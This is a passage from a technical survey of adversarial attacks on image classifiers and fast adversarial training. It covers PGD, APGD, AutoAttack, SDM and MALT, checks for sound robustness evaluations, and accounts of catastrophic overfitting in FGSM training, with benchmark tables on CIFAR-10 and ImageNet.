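Going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points, and the next 480 steps lowered it by less than 0.4 points. When accuracy levels off like this, more steps of the same attack will not help much, but a different attack may still find more adversarial examples. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 points.

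More recent attacks reach lower accuracies with far fewer steps. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, introduce an attack called Sequential Difference Maximization. It divides its steps into stages with different losses. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class, and later stages push down other classes by rank, so that more of the probability goes to the leading wrong class. On a ResNet-34 that had undergone adversarial training with PGD, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the accuracies were:

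| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 500 | 43.45% |
| Auto-PGD, 10 runs of 50 steps | 500 | 42.72% |
| SDM | 10 | 43.13% |
| SDM | 20 | 41.66% |
| SDM | 50 | 41.35% |
| SDM | 500 | 41.21% |

Ten steps of SDM lowered the network's accuracy slightly more than 500 steps of PGD. SDM also has diminishing returns, and going from 50 to 500 steps gained only 0.14 points. The comparison somewhat favours SDM, because Liu and colleagues chose how to divide it into stages by testing several options on networks that included this one. With ten steps, the worse of two divisions left the network with 44.90% accuracy, compared with 43.13% for the better one.

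The same study compared attacks at totals from 10 to 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD (APGD), the version of PGD that sets its own step size, improved the most as the total grew and levelled off only after about 500 iterations. It was weak at 20 or fewer, probably partly because the study divided small totals among five runs, so each run had only four steps at a total of 20. When Croce and Hein gave APGD its whole budget in one run, it reached a higher average loss than PGD with momentum at every budget they tried, from 25 to 1,000 steps. An evaluator with a very small budget should therefore use it on one run before adding restarts.

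The choice of loss can also make restarts less important. Sriramanan and colleagues proposed the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA), which maximises

L = max over wrong classes j of p_j(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

where x′ is the perturbed image and p is the list of class probabilities. The first two terms measure how close the model is to choosing a wrong class. The last term rewards any large change in the model's output, which smooths the loss in the early steps. The attack reduces λ to zero during the run, so that only the first two terms matter at the end.

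Sriramanan and colleagues tested GAMA on ten defended CIFAR-10 networks. One 100-step run of GAMA lowered every network's accuracy more than five 100-step runs of APGD with the DLR loss (described below), and it used a fifth of the computation. Four more runs of GAMA lowered accuracy by only another 0.12 to 0.35 points. For ten-step runs, they recommend a variant that replaces each PGD step with a weighted average of the current perturbation and the corner ε · sign(g). This average stays inside the ℓ∞ ball, so it needs no projection.

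### Reusing work between steps

Another way to save computation is to do less of it in each step. The image changes only slightly from one PGD step to the next, and so do many of the network's intermediate results. Hou and colleagues measured this in an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. In the seventeenth layer, the relative change between steps fell from 46.7% at the start of the run to 12.0% three steps later. In the first layer, it never exceeded about 1%.

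Spiking-PGD recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a chosen threshold, and otherwise reuses the layer's previous output. Reuse alone would break the link between the loss and the image, and the gradient through that layer would be zero. Spiking-PGD therefore passes the gradient back through the layer as if the layer had just computed the output.

For the same measured amount of computation, Spiking-PGD was stronger than PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, especially when little computation was allowed. It also saved more computation at smaller perturbation budgets, where the intermediate results change less. Hou and colleagues measure computation as the share of operations that the attack carries out in full. The saving in running time may be smaller, because the gradient still has to pass back through the reused layers. Spiking-PGD also approximates ordinary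 PGD, so it doesn't solve the problems that PGD still has when given enough steps.

Comparisons between attacks are fair only if each attack gets the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* (2024) gives each attack 2,000 queries per input. Some attacks search for the smallest successful perturbation, while PGD needs a fixed budget ε. AttackBench therefore runs PGD-type attacks in a search over ten values of ε and adjusts the number of steps to keep the total at 2,000, an average of 200 queries per value. It also reports forward passes, backward passes and running time separately, and tests different libraries' implementations of the same attack.

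### Why PGD can miss adversarial examples

PGD's usual loss, cross-entropy, can saturate. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD can't move. Restarts help only if the model is less certain elsewhere in the ball.

Cross-entropy can also be misleading when its gradient is large enough. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the model's answer depends on whether any other class has a higher one. Liu and colleagues give an example with two perturbed versions of the same CIFAR-10 image:

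| Version | Correct class | Most likely wrong class | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Right |
| B | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects version A, even though the model misclassifies only B. Liu and colleagues call inputs like A "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and estimate that they occur for 1.5% to 3% of images. They found these inputs by comparing PGD with other attacks, including C&W (Carlini and Wagner), which raises the highest wrong-class score relative to the correct-class score. On a ResNet-18, C&W succeeded on 190 images where PGD failed, and PGD's loss on those images was on average 0.105 higher than C&W's.

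PGD and C&W each fool the model on some images that the other misses, so neither is always the better attack. After 500 steps of each on the ResNet-34, 1.84% of all test images were fooled only by PGD and 1.57% only by C&W. Together the attacks reduced accuracy to 41.88%, compared with 43.45% for PGD alone and 43.72% for C&W alone. Running both takes 1,000 steps per image, but the gain of about 1.6 points over PGD alone is much larger than PGD usually gets from doubling its steps.

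PGD's fixed step size is another weakness. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. In every case the loss levelled off below the value APGD reached. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

PGD can fail against masked gradients even with a better loss and step size. Mosbach and colleagues used 10,000 runs to show that their clean logit pairing network was vulnerable, and few evaluators can do that many. For some defences, an attack that doesn't use gradients needs much less computation.

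### How APGD chooses its steps

APGD begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box, and gradually shortens them. The long steps explore the box, and the short ones raise the loss near the best point found so far. The user sets only the number of steps, N.

Each step combines a PGD step with some of the previous movement. Let z be the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from the current point x_k. APGD moves to

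x_(k+1) = clip(x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_(k−1)))

The last term is the momentum. At certain checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. With N = 100, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. The gaps shrink, so the attack explores for a long time before it settles on one area. At ε = 8 pixel levels, the first steps are 16 levels long, and three halvings reduce them to the 2 levels that Mądry and colleagues used.

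The two-input loss used earlier, L = δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − 1.5δ₁δ₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1, shows what momentum adds. With α = 2 and no momentum, PGD goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then alternates between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the losses are −0.3 and −2.7. With APGD's momentum and the same step size, the run is:

| Step | Point after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.30 |
| 2 | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.39 |
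| 3 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.24 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.65 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 2.30 |

Momentum shortens the jumps along the diagonal until the run reaches a point where the two gradient entries have different signs. From there the run reaches the maximum in two steps, without halving the step size. In larger problems momentum may not break the cycle, and the checkpoints then shorten the steps.

### A loss that ignores scale

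APGD still needs a loss that doesn't saturate. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which uses the class scores directly:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The numerator sets the sign of DLR, which is between −1 and 0 while the model is correct and positive once it is wrong. The denominator removes the effect of scale. With a score of 10 for the correct class and scores of 8 and 3 for two wrong classes, DLR is −2/7, or about −0.29, and it stays the same if all three scores are 100 times as large. The C&W loss has the same numerator but no denominator, so extreme scaling could still mask its gradient.

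Croce and Hein tested the step rule and the loss separately on 43 defended models. For each loss, they compared APGD with six versions of PGD that had the same number of steps, using three step sizes with and without momentum. The version of PGD that was most often strongest used momentum and steps of ε/4. The average robust accuracies were:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
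| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| C&W | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

With cross-entropy, APGD's step rule lowered the average by 0.84 points. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by another 5.47 points, so the loss mattered much more than the step size on these models. APGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 to 37 of the 43 models, depending on the loss. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where fixed steps of 2ε worked best.

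Whether DLR or cross-entropy gives the stronger attack depends on the model. Sriramanan and colleagues found that one run of APGD reduced the accuracy of a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method to 51.78% under cross-entropy, but only to 53.03% under DLR. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on SDM, reports the opposite for a network trained with a method called MART. Its accuracy fell to 53.19% under cross-entropy and 49.64% under DLR, each with 1,000 steps in total. Since nobody knows in advance which loss will work better on a new model, a careful evaluation uses both.

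### AutoAttack and what it still misses

AutoAttack runs APGD with both losses. It also runs FAB, which is Croce and Hein's minimum-perturbation attack, and Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and needs only the model's scores. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so masking them has no direct effect on it. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, which prevents evaluators from accidentally choosing weak ones.

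Melamed and colleagues counted the passes through the model for one image that survives the whole sequence:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy, one run | 100 | 100 |
| APGD with DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 7,827 | 1,900 |

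That is 9,727 passes, compared with two for FGSM and 400 for PGD with 20 steps and 10 runs. As with PGD, the average is lower because the model misclassifies most images before the later attacks run. The total can still be large. On ImageNet, AutoAttack took 111.92 hours on one graphics processor and SDM took 3.12, so Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack on only one of their six models. That model's accuracy was 29.48% under AutoAttack and 29.69% under SDM.

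When Croce and Hein retested the models with more computation, the one by Pang and colleagues lost all its reported robustness, but the one by Mądry and colleagues lost only three points. A PGD result can therefore be close to the AutoAttack result for straightforward adversarial training, but an evaluator can't assume this for a new defence.

AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. Its targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, although ImageNet has 999 wrong classes. A wrong class with a lower score can be easier to reach than one with a higher score. Suppose that in a linear model, one wrong class trails the correct class by 2 points and closes the gap by 1 point per unit of distance, while another trails by 5 points and closes the gap by 4 points per unit. The attack reaches the first class at a distance of 2 and the second at 1.25.

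MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, uses this idea to choose its target classes. It takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores, divides each score gap by the size of the corresponding gradient difference, and runs APGD against the nine classes with the smallest ratios. In two of their ImageNet examples, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score. MALT needs at most 1,900 passes, and it ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100.

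Across nine robust models, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and lowered robust accuracy by up to another 0.07 points, or seven of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. The gaps were somewhat larger in Liu and colleagues' 2025 tests of SDM on CIFAR-10, where four networks' accuracies were 0.19 to 0.71 points lower than under AutoAttack. For these models, AutoAttack's figure was close to what later attacks achieved, but it was only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

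### Checks on an evaluation

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for finding mistakes in an evaluation. Several of the checks compare attacks whose order of strength should be predictable:

- **Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks.** PGD searches the whole ball, which includes the point that FGSM reaches.
- **A larger perturbation budget should increase the success rate.** The larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one. FGSM can fail this check on an ordinary model because its longer step goes too far, so PGD gives a better test.
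- **Gradient attacks should do much better than random noise of the same size.** If they don't, their gradients may be telling them nothing.
- **The evaluation should include a gradient-free attack and a hard-label attack.** A hard-label attack sees only the predicted class, so neither masked gradients nor saturated scores can stop it.
- **An attack designed for the defence should beat the standard ones.** Otherwise the evaluator may not have found the defence's weak point.

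If FGSM beats PGD, the evaluator should first suspect the PGD attack. Its steps may add up to less than the budget, as in the network-traffic tests by Rajhans and Khawarev, or be so long that the attack cycles between the same points. The program may also return the last point instead of the most damaging one. If correcting these problems doesn't help, masked gradients are a likely cause. PGD may then wander near its starting point, while FGSM moves every input value by the full budget and can fool the model almost by chance. The evaluator can also count the images on which only FGSM succeeds. A few may appear because PGD can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, but a large number points to a fault. Either way, the evaluator should count those images as failures of the model.

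A defence called Sabre shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of Sabre's code broke the defence, and includes replies from the defence's authors. Responding to the comparison with single-step attacks, they said that iterative attacks would do better if they perturbed only images that the model still classified correctly. This means their attacks could fool the model and then keep perturbing the image until the model classified it correctly again, which is a reason to correct the attack and rerun the evaluation.

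Sabre's stated threat model also covered only attacks that use gradients, which excluded gradient-free attacks and random noise. But an attacker who can read a model's parameters can choose to ignore its gradients. Sabre's evaluation used five types of attack, including PGD, C&W and AutoAttack. The checklist warns that applying many nearly identical attacks is not useful, and several gradient attacks can all fail for the same reason.

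A model can pass the first check, that PGD is stronger than FGSM, and still not be robust. Sriramanan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 92.89% on unchanged images, 96.94% under FGSM and 0.00% under 20 steps of PGD.

### What a leaderboard figure establishes

Melamed and colleagues call RobustBench the standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, and AutoAttack was its leading attack when they wrote in 2024. They used its usual perturbation budgets and tested models from near the top of its rankings. The highest accuracies among the models they tested were:

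| Dataset | Unchanged images | Under AutoAttack | Under MALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 79.18% | 59.90% | 59.84% |

The close agreement between the two attacks is good evidence that the figures are nearly right, although both rely on APGD and could share a weakness. As an estimate of accuracy on new images, a robust accuracy of about 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly one point with 10,000 test images and three points with 1,000. This margin doesn't apply when comparing two attacks on the same model and images, because every extra adversarial example one attack finds is a definite failure that the other missed.

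Croce and Hein intended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation has very limited value without adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the particular defence. Standard attacks and their default settings come from tests on existing defences, so they may work poorly on a new one. An adaptive attack might replace an operation that has no derivative with a smooth approximation, average the gradient over a model's random choices, or maximise a loss that includes the defence's own detector. If the model's accuracy is lower under the adaptive attack than under AutoAttack, the lower figure becomes the best available upper bound on its robust accuracy.

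## Training models against a single-step attack

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of training images, so each extra gradient step in the attack increases the compute needed for training. FGSM takes only one step, and the best training methods based on it produce models almost as robust as PGD training does. But during single-step training, a model can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one pass through the data, while still withstanding FGSM.

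### What each step costs

Each time an image is used, ordinary training takes one gradient evaluation, FGSM training takes two and training against 7-step PGD takes eight, including the one for the parameter update. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes through them (epochs) take 5 million gradient evaluations with ordinary training, 10 million with FGSM training and 40 million with PGD training.

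"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, computes the gradients for the parameters and the perturbation in one backward pass. It uses each batch several times in a row, updating both each time, and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate. Wong, Rice and Kolter explain in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that this was much faster than PGD training but still took more than ten hours to produce a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, while ordinary training could take minutes.

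### FGSM with a random start

Wong and colleagues returned to plain FGSM, which researchers had long dismissed as a training method, and changed its starting point. For each image, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a random change between −ε and ε for every input value.
2. Compute the gradient at the resulting point.
3. Move every value by α along the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Clip the total change to the range from −ε to ε.

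The program then updates the model's parameters using the perturbed image. Tramèr and colleagues had already used a random step before FGSM, but their step was more restricted, and models trained with it had not withstood strong PGD attacks.

Wong and colleagues also borrowed speed-ups from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. The main ones were a learning rate that rises and then falls during the run, and arithmetic with fewer digits where full precision is unnecessary. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested each model with ten 50-step runs of PGD:

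| Training attack, all with the speed-ups | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
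| "Free" adversarial training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Starting from the previous batch's perturbation also worked, giving a robust accuracy of 42.37%, even though that perturbation was computed for different images. Wong and colleagues concluded that the important thing was to start somewhere other than the original image.

"Fast is better than free" describes training with random-start FGSM as just as effective as PGD training. That claim compares its 46.06% robust accuracy with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different architecture under a weaker attack. With the same speed-ups, PGD training reached 50.69% but took 5.7 times as long, so random-start FGSM provided most of the robustness in much less time.

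The method also worked on the larger photographs in ImageNet. With a budget of 2/255, it reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, compared with about 50 hours for "free" training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the FGSM runs in the table ended with zero robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The model becomes robust at first, then suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still withstands the single-step attack used in training.

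In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the model stayed robust to FGSM. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that the collapse took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. Someone who watched only accuracy on unchanged images and accuracy under FGSM would have thought training was going well.

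An earlier sign of the collapse was that the training attack's direction diverged from PGD's. The cosine similarity between the two directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. It was close to zero once the model had collapsed, so the directions were nearly orthogonal.

Images also lost their robustness at different times. About 16% of the images that had been robust became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to have a smaller gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, so the order depends partly on the images.

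### How the loss bends

As Tramèr and colleagues had found on ImageNet, training against a single step can bend the loss so that FGSM lands on a harmless point. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction, t pixel levels from the original image, is

L(t) = 0.1 + 1.2t − 0.15t²

The loss is 0.1 both at the original image and at t = 8, where FGSM ends. Halfway between them, at t = 4, the loss is 2.5, which is high enough to guarantee a wrong answer with ten classes. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches that peak in two steps. FGSM skips over it, so the training program computes a loss of only 0.1 and barely corrects the model.

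Kim and colleagues named this effect decision boundary distortion. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) explains that the model appears robust to the largest perturbation but fails against smaller ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that small perturbations became more harmful than large ones after the collapse. The paper suggests that new decision boundaries form around the perturbed images, so the model classifies those particular images correctly.

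*SORA* took a collapsed model that had trained with FGSM steps of 8/255 and tested it with steps of other lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. When the step was reversed, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the model handles perturbations of some sizes and fails at others.

The bend makes the gradient change direction inside the ℓ∞ ball. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment:

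average of cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is a random change inside the ball, and the average runs over images and random changes. The value is 1 if the loss is linear inside the ball, and about 0 if the gradients at the two points are almost perpendicular.

During FGSM training of a ResNet-18, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. In the same epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, PGD's average loss had never been more than 5% higher than FGSM's. FGSM had worked almost as well as PGD for training because the loss was nearly linear, and it stopped working once the loss no longer was. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced this collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require a deep network.

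Collapse is more likely when the FGSM step has a large effect on the loss. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient size and trained a separate model on each group with random-start FGSM. As the step size increased, the models trained on images with large gradients collapsed first.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. FGSM always moves to a corner of the ball, while random-start FGSM can end inside it, which might prevent the model from overfitting to the corners.

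Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with 10-step PGD and moving every finished perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training only on corners therefore did not reduce robust accuracy when the attack used several steps to find a good one.

Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. Suppose ε = 8 and α = 10 pixel levels, and an input value has a positive gradient entry. If its random start is −2 or higher, which happens 62.5% of the time, the total change reaches the upper limit of 8. Otherwise the change is between 2 and 8. The root-mean-square change is √50.5, or about 7.1 levels, compared with 8 for plain FGSM.

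If this explanation is right, a slightly shorter FGSM step should work as well as a random start. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 36.35% for full-size FGSM, 45.35% for FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255, and 45.60% for FGSM with a random start. The explanation also fits the failure at α = 16/255 in the runs by Wong and colleagues, because a step of 2ε takes every value to the edge from any starting point, which makes the perturbation as long as in plain FGSM.

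A random start only raises the budget at which training fails. With α = 1.25ε, random-start FGSM worked up to a budget of 9/255, but its robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Plain FGSM worked only up to 6/255. Early stopping kept robust accuracy above zero at larger budgets, but at 16/255 it was only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for 10-step PGD training.

### Weight drift or a learned trigger

The bent loss explains how a collapsed model can resist FGSM but fail against PGD. It doesn't explain why training produces such a model, and two accounts from 2026 give conflicting explanations.

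Pan attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. During training, Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights themselves. This averaged model kept 44% to 46% accuracy under 10-step PGD while the current model collapsed. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but after the collapse, the model lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy over the same path. On this account, training does almost nothing to stop the weights from drifting in this direction, because the loss hardly changes.

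*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. A backdoor attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the model later responds to the pattern instead of the image. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a trigger-like pattern for each class. The model can then use the perturbation itself to find the right answer, much as in label leaking.

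To test this, they added a term to the training loss that discourages perturbations from resembling the average perturbation for their class. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, ordinary random-start FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 21.00% when the extra term was included.

This result supports the trigger account but doesn't establish it, because other methods prevent the collapse without targeting class patterns. Another of their measurements is harder to reconcile with the account. A trigger that identifies the class should differ between classes, but the perturbations for different classes, which were clearly distinct in a stable model, overlapped completely in a collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as evidence that a separate pathway in the network now determines the gradient, and say that the trigger is only a small part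 of the perturbation in one of the two training methods they studied.

The two accounts conflict over whether the collapse lowers the training loss. A trigger would make the training examples easier, so learning it should lower the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy jump from 43.5% to 86.7%, which suggests that this happens, but Pan found that the training loss was no better after the collapse.

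However, Pan's figure of 7.5% may understate the change. The experiments used label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the model to give less confident answers. Even a perfect classifier therefore has a loss of roughly 1.5, while one that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the training loss is 1.9, a change of 7.5% is 0.14, about a third of the loss that training could still remove.

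They also disagree about where the damage lies in the network. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large deviations in some weights of collapsed models and suspect these weights form the trigger's pathway. Pan took a collapsed model with 4.3% robust accuracy and restored the 20% of its weight tensors that had changed most. Robust accuracy rose only to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, which suggests the damage was spread across the network. Pan used a budget of 8/255, while Zhao and colleagues used 16/255, so the collapse may not take the same form in both cases.

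Pan's explanation also fits poorly with plain FGSM training, the source of most of the measurements. The argument that an average stays safe assumes that the weights drift without a preferred direction. Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails in plain FGSM training, which eventually pulls the average along. A consistent direction suggests that something in the training does push the weights towards collapse.

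### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, is designed to keep the loss nearly linear. For each batch, it computes the input gradient at the original images and again at random points in the ball. It then adds to the training loss a penalty that shrinks as the cosine similarity between the two gradients rises. Reducing this penalty requires differentiating the gradients themselves with respect to the parameters, which takes extra backpropagation.

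In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the GradAlign penalty prevented collapse for budgets up to 16/255. But when Zhao and colleagues tested it at 16/255 in their own training set-up, training collapsed in all three runs. The best checkpoint had 17.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the final model had 0.00%.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes the noise instead of adding a penalty. It draws the random start from a range wider than ε, computes the gradient there and takes an FGSM step. It does not clip the total change, so some training images lie outside the ball. Sampling the noise requires no gradient computation, so N-FGSM takes almost the same compute as plain FGSM.

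The method's success suggests that a shorter perturbation can't be the only reason random starts help. If the noise ranges from −16 to 16 pixel levels and the gradient step is 8 levels, the root-mean-square change is √(16²/3 + 8²), or about 12.2 levels, which is larger than FGSM's 8. The larger noise also makes the end point harder to predict, which would prevent a model from being robust at only one distance.

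### SORA's second-order step size

SORA estimates how quickly the slope changes along the FGSM direction and adjusts the step size to match. Let g be the gradient at the random start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient at the perturbed image. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start of the step and p·g′ at the end. Their ratio is

v = (p·g′) / ‖g‖₁

The value of v is 1 if the loss is linear, 0 if the step ends at a peak, and negative if the step goes past the peak. For a quadratic loss, the slope falls at a constant rate, so replacing a step of size α with one of size α/(1 − v) would reach the peak exactly. For example, if a step of 4 levels halves the slope, the peak is 8 levels from the starting point.

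In practice, the method replaces α in this formula with a constant, 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and limits the resulting step size to 2ε. For ε = 8/255, the step size is at its maximum of 16 levels whenever v is above about 0.68, and is 6.4 levels when v is 0.2. SORA uses a running average of v over earlier batches, then gives each input value its own random step between zero and the calculated size.

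The second gradient, g′, adds almost no computation because the program already runs backpropagation on the perturbed image to update the parameters and only has to continue it to the input. SORA uses the new estimate for the next batch, assuming that the model changes little between batches.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step size for nearly the whole run, but on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting. The AutoAttack results show why that matters:

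| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 15.52% |
| SORA | 35.54% | 18.56% |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class version of ImageNet. *SORA* used the same settings for its own method on every dataset and the best published settings for the other methods. It also searched for better settings for those methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

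In the paper's tests on PathMNIST, the step size had a much larger effect than varying the perturbation, which the paper argues is important. SORA's accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the calculated step size, but only to 45.35% without the random variation between input values.

The cosine similarity between the same two gradients, called PertAlign, can also serve as a warning because it falls when the loss starts to curve. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

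### Changing the weights or the loss

Pan's remedy reverses the collapse after it begins. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with their running average.

Pan combined this with a training method that penalises differences between the model's scores on original and perturbed images. Without resets, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, all four runs stayed robust and averaged 50.45%. In one run, the reset came too late because raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed it by an epoch. By then the average had degraded too, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

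Four successful runs don't prove that the method is reliable. Pan points out that they are statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. Plain FGSM training reached only 38.34% even with resets.

Zhao and colleagues instead penalise weights that deviate strongly from their layer's average weight size. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, all three runs stayed stable and ended with 15.70% average accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% without the penalty. Ordinary L2 regularisation, which penalises all large weights, did not prevent the loss of robustness.

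You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the single-step attack but replace the loss. Write z for the model's scores on the original image and z′ for its scores on the perturbed one. Cross-entropy curves upwards as a function of the scores, but only by a limited amount, so

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The right-hand side is the training loss. Its last term penalises any change in the scores, even if the model still classifies the perturbed image correctly. This makes it harder for a model to lower the loss by making FGSM examples unusually easy. It offers less protection if the scores change halfway along the step and then return to their original values, because the loss depends only on the scores at the two ends of the step. You and Lee report that the new loss made several existing methods more robust without much extra training time.

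### The FastAT Benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the networks and training schedules differ, so Pan and Yao (2026) re-implemented more than twenty methods in one codebase for *FastAT Benchmark*. They trained every model for 100 epochs without extra data and ran each method three times. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on validation images. Choosing checkpoints this way lets plain FGSM keep some of the robustness it had before a collapse.

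On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, the results included:

| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Under AutoAttack | Minutes | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 | 1.39 GB |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 | 1.30 GB |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 | 1.90 GB |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 44 | 2.54 GB |
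| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 | 2.01 GB |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 | 1.39 GB |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 | 1.39 GB |

NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs on original and perturbed images across a whole batch. LIET removes label information that could help the model overfit. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from a perturbation it saved in an earlier epoch.

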